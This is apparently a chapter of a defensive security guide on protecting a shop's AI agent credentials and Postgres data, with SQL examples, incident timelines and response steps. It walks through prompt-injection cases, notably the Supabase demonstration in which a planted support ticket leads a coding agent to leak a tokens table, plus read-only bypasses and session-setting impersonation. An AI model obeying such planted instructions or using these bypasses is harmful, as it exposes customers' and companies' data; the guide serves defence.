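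Letting data build up on the platform is still unsafe after the redesign. By default, Composio keeps the full content of requests and responses for up to a year, which for the shop would include customers' complaints. Composio's customers can turn this off for new calls, but content already stored remains until it expires.

Some vendors let customers hold the master key. WorkOS (2025), which sells login and user-management software, lets businesses encrypt its vault's data keys with a key in their own Amazon cloud account. Businesses can see when the vault uses their key and can disable the key. Composio goes further. Only a small program running in the customer's cloud handles readable credentials, so an attacker who copied everything on Composio's own computers would get only encrypted tokens.

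Customer-held keys have two limits. Composio still directs the calls, so an attacker in its systems could probably send requests through the customer's program until the customer disables the key. Disabling the key only makes the stored copies of the credentials unreadable. A token that someone has already decrypted and copied keeps working until it expires or the service that issued it cancels it, contrary to O'Leary's claim that every credential "goes dead immediately".

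The shop has four connections, and three of its credentials are already in one configuration file. A small broker on the office machine, running under its own user account, would protect them from hostile connectors without putting them in a hosted vault, which is a target for attackers anywhere. Someone would have to maintain the broker. A hosted vault makes more sense for a company with hundreds of users to connect, which should ask for either separate approval of each decryption or encryption keys that it holds itself.

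### Credential types and attacks

The table assumes that services check audiences and keys correctly. The last column applies to a connector that misleads the agent, as in the false claim about fraud screening.

| Credential | A thief copies it from the agent's machine | A hostile service tries it elsewhere | A misled agent makes a harmful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Works until the shop changes it, unless the database blocks the thief's address | Works wherever the shop reused it | Succeeds if the account allows it |
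| API key | Usually works until the shop replaces it | Works wherever the shop reused it | Succeeds if the key allows it |
| Access token with an audience | Works until it expires, often within an hour | Fails | Succeeds if the scopes allow it |
| Access and refresh tokens together | Work until the refresh token expires or the server cancels it | The access token fails, and the service never receives the refresh token | Succeeds if the scopes allow it |
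| Access token tied to a key | Fails without the private key | Fails | Succeeds if the scopes allow it |
| Any credential in a broker | The thief finds only a session key, which works through the broker | Depends on the type of credential | Fails if a rule for that request forbids it |

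## Setting permissions in the database

Postgres cannot distinguish a query that began with an employee's question from one that began with a false claim from the label vendor, so the shop has to choose permissions that limit the harm from a hostile query. The Postgres connector's service account can currently read every table and change orders.

The examples below are in SQL, a language for querying databases, and use a customers table and an orders table. In Postgres, accounts are called roles.

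### A separate account for each connector

If two connectors share an account, the database gives both the same access. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, compared the permissions requested in the setup instructions of 254 public SQL database connectors with the operations in their code. For 207 connectors (81.5%), the instructions requested more than the code used. Forty-seven requested superuser, root or all privileges, though 31 of those only read and added rows. The comparison leaves out queries that a connector receives only at run time, so some connectors with a general SQL tool may need more than their code suggests, but one connector recommended a superuser just to read three tables of metadata.

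For support work, the shop can create an account that only reads:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_read LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 3;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO support_read;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO support_read;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, customers TO support_read;
ALTER ROLE support_read SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

This account cannot change an order because nobody has granted it that right. The last line makes read-only transactions the default, but any session can switch that setting off, so it is only a second barrier.

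The account should not be a superuser or own the tables. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) warns that superusers and similar administrator accounts bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other users' sessions.

### Read-only modes that failed

Many connectors have their own read-only mode, but it is weaker protection than denying write permission in the database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how an attacker could bypass this mode in Anthropic's reference connector for Postgres.

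1. The connector opened a read-only transaction, in which Postgres refuses any change.
2. It then passed on the SQL from the agent's tool call.
3. The database driver accepted several commands in one string. A hostile string could start with the command that ends a transaction and continue with one that deletes every table.
4. Postgres carried out the deletion because the read-only transaction was already over.

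Another researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the connector's first release. Zed Industries published a fixed copy in April 2025. Anthropic fixed its own code on 29 May but archived the connector the same day. In August the npm package still had the flaw and was being downloaded about 21,000 times a week.

The fix sends the SQL as a prepared statement, which can hold only one command, and closes the database connection after each call. Before the fix, the connector reused its connections, so even through an account with few permissions, one user could set the query time limit to one millisecond and make other users' queries on that connection fail. Datadog Security Labs recommends a restricted account regardless, and advises against using the archived connector with any database where changes would do harm.

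Similar mistakes have appeared since. The connector described in OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* checked only that a query started with SELECT. Before version 1.1.7, AWS's Postgres connector relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. According to a second AWS bulletin (2026), an attacker could also use those versions to run operating-system commands from the default read-only mode if the database account was a superuser or had permission to run programs on the server. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found read-only bypasses in 14 SQL connectors in July 2026. The article misdates Datadog's study by eight months, so its count deserves some caution.

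AWS calls a dedicated account with only the necessary permissions the strongest control, since it works regardless of what SQL reaches the database.

A company that cannot split up a shared account could instead limit each connector through the operating system. Ma and colleagues built a prototype that runs in the Linux kernel, on the machine that hosts both the connector and the database. It gives each connector a maximum permission level (reading, changing data or administration) and blocks commands above that level. In tests with 123 working connectors, the prototype blocked the forbidden commands and let normal work continue. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and lowered median throughput by 13.6%.

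The prototype classifies commands by their first keyword and inspects only certain kinds of database message. Prepared statements, including those in the repaired Postgres connector, would probably pass unchecked. The prototype also does not limit which tables a connector may read.

### Column permissions and views

A read-only account can still copy every table it can read, and models may be less cautious about copying data than about destroying it. In tests of four models, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that attacks aimed at destroying data or disrupting infrastructure were more likely to make the model cautious.

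A label requires only a name, an address and a parcel weight, so the shop can withhold the other columns:

```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON orders, customers FROM support_read;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, weight_g)
  ON orders TO support_read;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, address)
  ON customers TO support_read;
```

The first line is needed because permission to read a whole table overrides any limit on its columns. Queries that request all columns with an asterisk will now fail, so the tool's description should list the permitted columns.

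Column permissions also work for changes. Suppose a second account handles edits:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id), UPDATE (status)
  ON orders TO support_edit;
```

The false sorting depot attack would now fail because this account cannot change an address. The account could still mark every order as cancelled with one command.

A view, which is a stored query that can be read like a table, can limit rows as well as columns:

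```sql
CREATE VIEW recent_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT o.order_id, o.status, o.weight_g, c.name, c.address
FROM orders o JOIN customers c USING (customer_id)
WHERE o.ordered_on > current_date - 90;
GRANT SELECT ON recent_orders TO support_read;
```

The security_barrier option stops callers from adding conditions that reveal the hidden rows. The shop can then revoke the account's direct access to both tables. If the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, a thief with the password could copy about 90,000 orders instead of the details of 2,000,000 customers. Copying those orders at 5,000 rows a second would take 18 seconds, so the view reduces the loss but doesn't leave anyone time to react.

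### Row-level security and the user's identity

Row-level security lets the database decide row by row what an account may read or change. The shop could use it to show employees only the orders assigned to them. Since all employees share the connector's account, a common design has the connector store the employee's name in a session setting before each query:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
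CREATE POLICY assigned_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_read
  USING (assigned_to = current_setting('app.employee', true));
```

If Anna is logged in, the connector sets app.employee to "anna", and Postgres returns only her orders. But any session may change this setting. If the connector has a tool for free SQL, hostile text can lead the model to send:

```sql
SELECT set_config('app.employee', 'ben', false);
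```

Postgres now returns Ben's orders, and the attacker can repeat this for every employee. The command starts with SELECT and changes no table, so a simple read-only filter lets it through. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, this function was missing from AWS's list of forbidden inputs. The new name can also persist on a reused connection and affect the next employee. Resetting the name before each call is not a complete fix, because a single statement can change the name and read the table. A thief with the connector's password can choose a name without tricking anyone.

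The rule is reliable only if the database verifies the identity itself. The shop can give each employee a database account and base the rule on the login:

```sql
CREATE ROLE anna LOGIN IN ROLE support_read;
ALTER POLICY assigned_orders ON orders
  USING (assigned_to = session_user);
```

Only a superuser can change session_user after login. current_user is less safe because an account that belongs to several roles can change it by switching between them. Using session_user means that the connector must log in with Anna's own credential, ideally through a broker, and that employees can't share database connections. An attacker who plants hostile text in Anna's session can still reach her orders, but not Ben's.

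A view can expose rows that the caller could not read directly. It normally reads its tables with its owner's permissions, and a table's owner is exempt from that table's row rules by default. Postgres 15 added an option called security_invoker, which applies the caller's permissions and row rules instead.

### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, General Analysis demonstrated what happens when an agent uses an account that is exempt from row rules. The target was a support database on Supabase, a platform that hosts Postgres databases. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the attack:

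1. The attacker files a support ticket with instructions for the developer's coding agent. The agent should read a private table called integration_tokens and add its contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asks the agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket through Supabase's connector, which uses a privileged account called service_role.
4. If the model follows the instructions, it reads the tokens and writes them into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

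The attack needed only one connector, which also provided the route for sending data back to the attacker. The stolen table held credentials for other services, so a single ticket could have given the attacker access to those services too.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the claim that the connector bypassed row-level security, but acknowledges that it ran with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Postgres applied its rules correctly and those rules exempt the connector's account. Supabase reported in September 2025 that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

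Supabase had already begun recommending read-only mode and wrapping query results in a warning not to follow instructions inside them. One of its engineers wrote on Hacker News that the published attacks stopped working after these changes, but described them as mitigations and said prompt injection was still an unsolved problem. Willison points out that read-only mode keeps the attacker from getting the data out through the ticket, because the agent can no longer write to it. In the shop, the attacker could still get the data out through the label connector.

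In May 2026, Supabase still advised users never to use its connector with production data. Its current guidance allows this when a task requires evidence from production. In that case, Supabase advises users to limit the connector to one project, turn on read-only mode, enable only the tool groups they need and request as little data as possible. It also advises them not to offer the connector to their own customers, because the connector runs with a developer's permissions.

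Read-only mode now runs queries under a read-only Postgres account, which is a much firmer limit than a filter in the connector, but users have to select this mode. Without it, the connector may ask for confirmation before a destructive command. Supabase warns that the connector can miss such commands and that some hosts answer the request automatically.

### Fixed queries instead of free SQL

Support staff ask the same few questions all day, so their agent doesn't need to write SQL. The shop can store the query for a label as a function:

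```sql
CREATE FUNCTION label_details(wanted bigint)
RETURNS TABLE (name text, address text, weight_g int)
LANGUAGE sql STABLE SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
  SELECT c.name, c.address, o.weight_g
  FROM public.orders o
  JOIN public.customers c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
  WHERE o.order_id = wanted
$$;
REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION label_details(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION label_details(bigint) TO support_read;
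```

SECURITY DEFINER makes the function run with its owner's permissions, so the shop can revoke the account's access to the tables and views. The search_path line prevents a caller from substituting a different table or function with the same name. The REVOKE line is easy to forget, and without it every account in the database could call the function. If the owner is exempt from row rules, the function itself has to check which orders the employee may see.

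The connector then offers the agent one tool with one argument, the order number. Hostile text can still make the model request the wrong order. But it cannot add a table, a column or a second command to the query, as long as the connector passes the number as a parameter instead of pasting it into a SQL string.

A thief with the password could bypass the tool, log in to the database directly, and call the function for every order number in a single statement. The function limits which columns leave the database, but the shop needs another control to limit how many customers' data can be retrieved.

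### Row and rate limits

Limiting the number of rows each query returns is easy. *SQL Query Engine* (2026), for example, returns at most 50 by default. The limit does little to stop a caller who can write their own SQL, because they can query again for the next 50 rows or combine all the email addresses into one long string, which counts as a single row.

Postgres has no built-in limit on the number of queries per minute. A counter inside the function would be unreliable, because a caller who can run arbitrary SQL can read the answer and then roll back the transaction, which also undoes the count. Putting the limit in a small lookup service that alone holds the database password is safer. This service accepts an order number, counts the request and calls the function. Other programs on the office machine can send it requests, but not SQL.

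Suppose the service returns one customer at a time and allows 60 lookups a minute:

60 lookups a minute × 60 minutes = 3,600 rows an hour

2,000,000 rows ÷ 3,600 rows an hour ≈ 556 hours, or about 23 days

Without a limit, the same theft took 400 seconds. The shop would now lose 1% of the table only if it missed the attack for more than five and a half hours.

| Limit | Most rows in a day | Time to copy 2,000,000 rows |
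|---|---|---|
| None, at 5,000 rows a second | The whole table | 400 seconds |
| 60 lookups a minute, day and night | 86,400 | 23 days |
| 60 lookups a minute, eight hours a day | 28,800 | 69 days |
| 250 lookups a day | 250 | About 22 years |

The calculation assumes that every lookup returns a new customer and that the attacker can find valid order numbers, for instance by counting upwards. Repeat customers or random order numbers would slow the attack. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no other route to the table and that the limit covers all sessions together. If each session had its own limit, ten sessions could copy the table in just over two days.

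The last row also applies the daily quota for label requests to lookups. The shop can add a per-minute limit and let a manager raise the daily quota before a busy season. Neither limit protects a particular customer, because an attacker needs only one lookup to get that customer's address.

### Where a login may come from

Postgres can refuse a correct password if it comes from the wrong address. The rules are in a file called pg_hba.conf, and Postgres applies the first line that matches:

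```text
# type    database  user          address         method
hostssl   shop      support_read  192.0.2.10/32   scram-sha-256
host      all       support_read  all             reject
```

The first line lets the account log in over an encrypted connection from the lookup service's machine. The second rejects its logins from every other network address, even if a later line would allow them. An administrator should place both lines above any general rules and add a similar pair for each other service account.

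The lookup service should run on a machine without third-party connectors. If it shared the office machine with the label package, a stolen password would work from there. A cloud database may also receive all office traffic from one public address, and the rule then cannot distinguish between office machines. A private network connection to the lookup service avoids this.

If an outside service needs to log in to the database, as Anodot did before attackers stole its credentials, the shop can accept that service's logins only from the vendor's IP addresses. This stops a thief elsewhere on the internet, but not one working from inside the vendor's systems.

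### Leaving the permissions to the model

Some developers describe a user's permissions in the prompt and rely on the model to write only permitted queries. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) tested how well this works. They added realistic job roles and column permissions to three collections of database questions, then gave 13 models each question with the role and its permissions.

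GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases in the easiest collection, 10.5% in the second and 17.8% in the hardest. Some of these violations would not expose data, because the count includes queries that used only permitted columns to answer a question the model should have refused. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In the second collection, hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the models led DeepSeek's coding variant to break the rules less often, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%, partly because it guessed the names of hidden columns.

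Extra training on permitted and forbidden requests made Llama3-SQLCoder safer but less useful. Its violation rate fell from 50.4% to 5.6% in the easiest collection. However, it wrongly refused 20.4% of all requests, and its share of correct, permitted answers to legitimate requests fell from 60.5% to 45.2%.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found a similar weakness in tool permissions. With the best prompt, up to 37% of adversarial attempts still got through, while a proxy that enforced the permissions outside the model reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

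A database with the right permissions blocks every query for a forbidden column, whichever model wrote it. But Fei and Yang point out that the employee may get an error instead of an answer, even when a permitted query could have answered the question. The shop should therefore describe the permitted columns to the model so that fewer queries fail, and rely on Postgres to enforce the permissions.

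### The cost for open-ended analysis

Fixed queries suit support work better than analysis. A sales analyst may ask which carrier damages the most parcels in each region, then follow up on whatever looks odd. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that fixed queries require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. It proposes that the database track how data flows into each result. An agent could then write any query but would never receive, for example, text that nobody has checked for instructions.

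Until databases offer such rules, the shop can allow free SQL on a narrower set of data:

```sql
CREATE ROLE analysis_read LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO analysis_read;
CREATE VIEW parcel_stats AS
SELECT ordered_on, carrier, left(postcode, 2) AS area,
       weight_g, status
FROM orders;
GRANT SELECT ON parcel_stats TO analysis_read;
```

This view contains no names or addresses. It also leaves out anything customers wrote, so a customer cannot use it to send instructions to the model. The analyst can compare carriers and regions, but cannot check whether the same few customers keep reporting damage. Adding a random number for each customer would make that possible, but would make it easier to identify people from their pattern of orders. Permissions cannot prevent such deductions. In an example from Fei and Yang, someone with permission to read hourly wages and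 hours worked can calculate the salaries that the rules were meant to hide.

Some analysis needs the customers' own words, such as a search for common complaints. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which the model writes the code for an analysis, and conventional software runs it without showing the model any of the data. Instructions hidden in a complaint then cannot reach the model. But the model also cannot summarise the complaints, which is often what the analyst wants. For summaries, the shop can run a separate session that can read a database view of the complaint texts without customer details, but has no tool that can send data out or change an order.

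## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

The lookup service limits a thief to 3,600 customer rows an hour, so the size of a theft now depends on how soon somebody notices it and disables the credential. Theft is hard to notice because a stolen token is still valid, and the log shows an approved application reading data it is allowed to read. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes how thieves read Salesforce data through the same interfaces as legitimate applications, so their activity appeared normal.

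### Signs of a stolen credential

A thief usually works from a different computer than the one the connector runs on. Larsen and colleagues list 20 network addresses from the Drift theft, and 18 of them were exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A sales chat application has no reason to use Tor. They also list names the attacker gave to programs, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". These names help in a search afterwards but are a poor basis for an alarm, since an attacker can choose any name.

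The queries may also look wrong. A connector tends to repeat the same few queries, while a thief first has to find out what is there. The Drift attacker counted the records in four tables and requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. For Snowflake, Mitiga's *ShinyHunters & Rockstar* (2026) recommends alarms for three events:

- a service account logs in from an unfamiliar address
- a user explores the database rapidly at the start of a session
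- a service account creates an external stage, a named location outside the warehouse to which Snowflake can copy data

Mitiga, which sells threat detection, gives no false-alarm rates for these rules. The rules are still a sensible start, because software behaves more consistently than people do.

A search for secrets is visible only if the thief searches inside the service. The Drift attacker exported the data first and searched it afterwards, so the search left no trace in Salesforce. The shop can plant a decoy for this case, such as a fake complaint that contains the key to an empty account. Any attempt to use the key would set off an alarm.

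If the label connector misleads the agent, the calls still come from the usual machine and program. The remaining signs of misuse are lookups for orders that no employee mentioned, or several lookups for a single label. To spot them, the shop has to compare the database's log with what employees asked for.

### Linking a database query to a request

The host can create a random call ID for every tool call and send it with the request. Each program that handles the request then writes the ID in its own log.

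| Log | What it records with the call ID |
|---|---|
| Host | Time, employee, agent, session, connector and version, tool, arguments |
| Credential broker | Connection, destination, whether a rule allowed the request |
| Lookup service | Caller's address, order number, rows returned |
| Postgres | Time, database account, client address, query |

The lookup service can pass the ID to Postgres before each query:

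```sql
SET application_name = 'call-7c41e9';
```

An administrator also has to turn on query logging and add the application name to each log line, with the settings log_statement and log_line_prefix.

A thief can invent an ID, so a program should compare the database's log with the host's log every few minutes. A query without a matching tool call in the host's log suggests that someone used the password outside the agent's sessions. The program should also flag an ID that appears twice, or a query for a different order than the one in the tool call. The host's log has to list all the connectors in the session so that investigators can trace a query back to a connector that misled the agent, because the agent calls the Postgres tool and not the hostile one.

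The shop can match its own records to the logs of most outside services by user and time, although it cannot add its call ID to those logs. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log that lists the user, the application's ID, the method called, the scope, the network address and the size of each response. The log includes individual calls only in some of the more expensive editions of Google Workspace. Customers with other editions can see that an employee authorised an application, but not what the application then read.

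The shop should store its logs on a machine that no connector can reach, because a hostile package on the office machine could delete any logs kept there. It should log row counts instead of the rows themselves, because logging the rows would make the log a second copy of the customer table. It should also keep the logs for several months. Google's investigators confirmed the misuse of Drift's email tokens 19 days after it happened, and a company that kept its logs for only a week would have already deleted the ones from that day.

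A simple alarm on lookup volume is also worth having. The shop prints 200 labels in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour. If the alarm goes off at 100 lookups in an hour, a thief at the maximum rate of 60 a minute would trigger it in less than two minutes. A thief who stays below 100 an hour would need more than two years to copy the table.

### The order of response

Suppose the logs show that the label package has copied the shop's other credentials.

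1. **Stop the connector.** An administrator turns it off in the host, ends its process and disconnects the office machine from the network. The machine should stay on, because a shutdown erases evidence in its memory. A connector that is still running could steal the replacement credentials as well. At Klue, the attacker had added code that collected tokens, and CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* lists the removal of that code among the company's first measures.
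2. **Preserve the logs.** Someone copies the logs of the host, the broker, the database and each outside service. The Drift attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and customers could also ask Salesforce for the exact queries.
3. **Revoke tokens at the service that issued them.** This should include the refresh token. It should also cover every service the connector could reach, even if misuse has appeared in only one. Vimeo's attackers, for example, claimed to have used Google BigQuery as well as Snowflake, according to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026).
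4. **Replace API keys and database passwords.** In routine rotation, the old key keeps working until every program has the new one. After a theft, the shop should cancel the old key first and accept the interruption.
5. **Search the stolen data for more secrets.** Besides words such as "password", Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for "AKIA", which begins the identifiers of long-lived AWS keys, and "snowflakecomputing.com". They also suggest searching for the addresses of the company's own login pages. Each working secret sends the shop back to step 2 for another service.
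6. **Reconnect with less access.** The shop creates new credentials on a clean machine, with only the permissions that the connector's work requires.

Copying the logs (step 2) delays revoking the credential (step 3). With a limit of 60 rows a minute, an attacker could take at most 600 rows during ten minutes of copying, and the logs are probably worth that loss. If the stolen credential has no such limit, two people should do the steps at the same time, or the shop should revoke the credential first.

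For Postgres, a new password is not enough, because sessions that are already open continue to work. An administrator should block new logins first and then end the open sessions:

```sql
ALTER ROLE support_read NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'support_read';
```

Logins should be blocked before open sessions are ended, because otherwise the thief's program could reconnect between the two steps. The administrator can then set a new password and allow logins again. Setting the password with the \password command in psql, the standard Postgres client, keeps the readable password out of the server's log.

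A thief may also have created access that does not depend on the stolen credential. Tech Jacks Solutions advises Anodot's customers to check their Snowflake login and query histories and look for unauthorised data shares. A share gives another Snowflake account access to data, so it would still work after a password change.

### What Composio could not revoke

Step 3 is harder when a platform holds the tokens. Deleting a connection at Composio may leave its token valid, so the platform has a separate function that sends a revocation request to the service. The shop should use that function before deleting the connection, because a revocation request normally has to include the token. Hyperagent gave its users a similar warning about its disconnect button.

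After the May break-in, Composio revoked tokens for about 100 connectors, nearly all of which used OAuth. It could revoke API keys for only seven connectors, including those for Vercel and Algolia, because most services offer no way for a platform to cancel a customer's key. For the other services that used API keys, the customers' own users had to log in and replace the key. Composio also asked more than 50 companies to find and cancel exposed credentials on their side.

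Some OAuth tokens could not be revoked by request either. If an administrator had approved an application for a whole company, Google could refuse to revoke its token with the message "token is not revocable", although the token still worked. The administrator then had to remove the application in Google's console. Composio put the share of connections it could not revoke at under 5%. If that is a share of all its roughly 1.7 million active connections, up to 85,000 could be affected.

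Customers also received conflicting information. On 24 May, Composio listed Vercel among the services whose API keys it had revoked. In an update the same day, Hyperagent told users that neither company could invalidate their Vercel keys. A user could find out whether the old key still worked by trying it. Hyperagent independently checked that the OAuth tokens no longer worked.

Composio asked customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, but Hyperagent put the earliest possible exposure about two hours before that. A customer searching its logs for the 24 attacker addresses that Composio published should start from the earlier time.

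Composio's emergency measures blocked some legitimate connections. The company restricted existing API keys to the network addresses that each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident, so an agent that had since moved to a new address got a 403 error even with a valid key. The shop should expect such errors after an incident and add the new address to the permitted list instead of creating a key that works from anywhere.

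### Access granted through personal Claude accounts

According to reports in September 2026, administrators could not see or revoke some of the access that employees had granted through personal Claude accounts. Shortly before those reports, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) described a wave of account thefts involving infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from a computer.

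According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, every Claude user can connect Gmail, Calendar and Drive, so an employee could link a work mailbox to a personal Claude account. A thief who stole that Claude session could then ask Claude to read the mail without needing a Google token. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends an email, but that request would go to the thief.

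Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* quotes at length from an Anthropic notice that a recipient posted. Anthropic wrote that thieves had used stolen sessions to consume the victims' usage. It signed out those sessions, which makes the stolen copies useless, and removed saved payment cards. The published part of the notice does not mention connectors, so it does not support the claim about administrators or the idea that thieves read anyone's mail.

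According to Google's documentation, a Workspace administrator can list every outside application that has accessed the company's data. An application usually appears on the list within 24 to 48 hours of being granted access. The administrator can block an application completely. Restricting a service such as Gmail revokes the tokens of all applications that the company has not marked as trusted. Push Security describes a page in the administrator console that lists the applications connected to a single employee's account.

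A company has no administrative control over an employee's personal Claude account, and Google's log doesn't identify the Claude account behind a grant. If the company also uses Claude for work, it may be unable to tell personal connections from work ones, and blocking Claude would cut off both. Revoking one employee's token is less disruptive, but according to 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace*, the employee can grant access again unless an administrator also blocks the application.

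Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can prevent new connections of this kind. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting for 21 connectors, including Gmail, Slack and HubSpot, that lets work addresses be connected only from the company's own Claude accounts. Administrators get no notice of blocked attempts. Existing connections stay open, so after turning the setting on, the shop should revoke the old grants at Google and have employees reconnect from their work accounts.

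Other applications need an alert. Detection.FYI's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* provides a rule that flags an application the first time it appears, and recommends checking its scopes and the time and address of the grant. This rule would miss a personal Claude account at a company that already uses Claude, because the application is not new.

### How quickly companies cut off access

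| Stolen access | First known misuse | When access ended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens for Salesforce | 8 August 2025 | 20 August | 12 days |
| Drift tokens for Google email | 9 August 2025 | About 28 August | 19 days |
| Anodot credentials for Snowflake | Unknown | Snowflake had locked accounts by 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| API keys for Composio | 21 May 2026 | Composio deleted the last old keys from late on 23 May | About 70 hours |
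| Klue tokens for Salesforce | 11 June 2026 | Between 12 and 17 June | 1 to 6 days |

In the Drift breach, almost all of the delay in cutting off access came before anyone acted. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked the Salesforce connections the next day. The thefts that Larsen and colleagues observed had stopped by 18 August, so the attacker may have finished before the revocation. Revoking the email tokens took longer because Salesloft at first thought only the Salesforce connection was affected.

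Anodot's response looks faster, but nobody has published when the thefts began. Snowflake locked the possibly affected accounts within three days of the outage of Anodot's connectors, but that outage could have been part of either the attack or Anodot's response. Mitiga writes that the attack went from first access to publication in less than two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the attackers' hint that they had been inside Anodot for some time. Locking accounts could not recover data that had already been stolen, and on 12 April ShinyHunters published 78.6 million records from the game developer Rockstar Games.

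The same attackers also tried their stolen tokens on Salesforce, which reportedly stopped them before they got any data. RH-ISAC repeats ShinyHunters' own statement that "AI detection" blocked the attempt. Nobody has explained publicly which sign led to the block, and Mitiga calls the details "murky". Still, a block by the receiving service has a clear advantage because it doesn't have to wait for the vendor or the customer to act.

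In the Klue case, Datadog Security Labs reports that the attacker had already begun querying customers' data by the time Klue alerted them on 13 June. Salesforce disabled the integration on 17 June, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), several days after Klue had shut down the affected service.

### What a delay costs in rows

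If a thief uses the shop's lookup service day and night, and each lookup returns a new customer, then

rows lost = 3,600 × hours until access ends

| Time until access ends | Rows lost | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 4.3% |
| 10 days | 864,000 | 43% |
| 19 days, as with Drift's email tokens | 1,641,600 | 82% |

Ten days is a realistic delay, since the Drift exports went on for that long. Stopping the theft within an hour instead would keep 860,400 of the shop's rows from being stolen. With the quota of 250 lookups a day, however, a thief could take only 2,500 rows even if nobody noticed for ten days. A small company that cannot have someone on call at night should therefore set the quota first, then work on its response time.

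### Rehearsing the response

The shop can stage a theft to measure how long its response takes. The rehearsal needs test accounts at the outside services, the same alarms as the real system, and a copy of the database filled with invented customers.

1. A colleague outside the response team copies the test credentials to another computer. At a time that only a manager knows, the colleague starts to read rows at the maximum rate.
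2. A script on that computer tries the database password, the API key and the access token once a minute and records whether each still works.
3. The team responds in the order above, as it would to a real theft.
4. The colleague notes when the first query ran, when the alarm went off, when somebody began to act and when each credential last worked.
5. At the end, the colleague tries the refresh token once. Trying it earlier could spoil the test, because a server that sees the same refresh token twice may cancel it without any action by the team.

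Suppose the thief runs the first query at 14:00, the alarm goes off at 14:02, somebody reads it at 14:40 and the password stops working at 15:15. At 60 rows a minute, the thief takes 4,500 rows, including 2,280 while the alarm is unread. The shop would therefore gain most by sending the alarm to a phone instead of a shared mailbox.

The script may also show that a service still accepts an access token after the team has revoked it. In that case, the shop should count the token's remaining lifetime as part of the response time, or request tokens that expire sooner.

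The shop should hold at least one rehearsal on a weekend, with someone in the list's owner column unavailable. If only the sales analyst can cancel the warehouse key, the shop needs a second person who can do it. The shop should also time the label vendor's response to a request to revoke a test connection, since a real theft may involve a credential that only the vendor can cancel.
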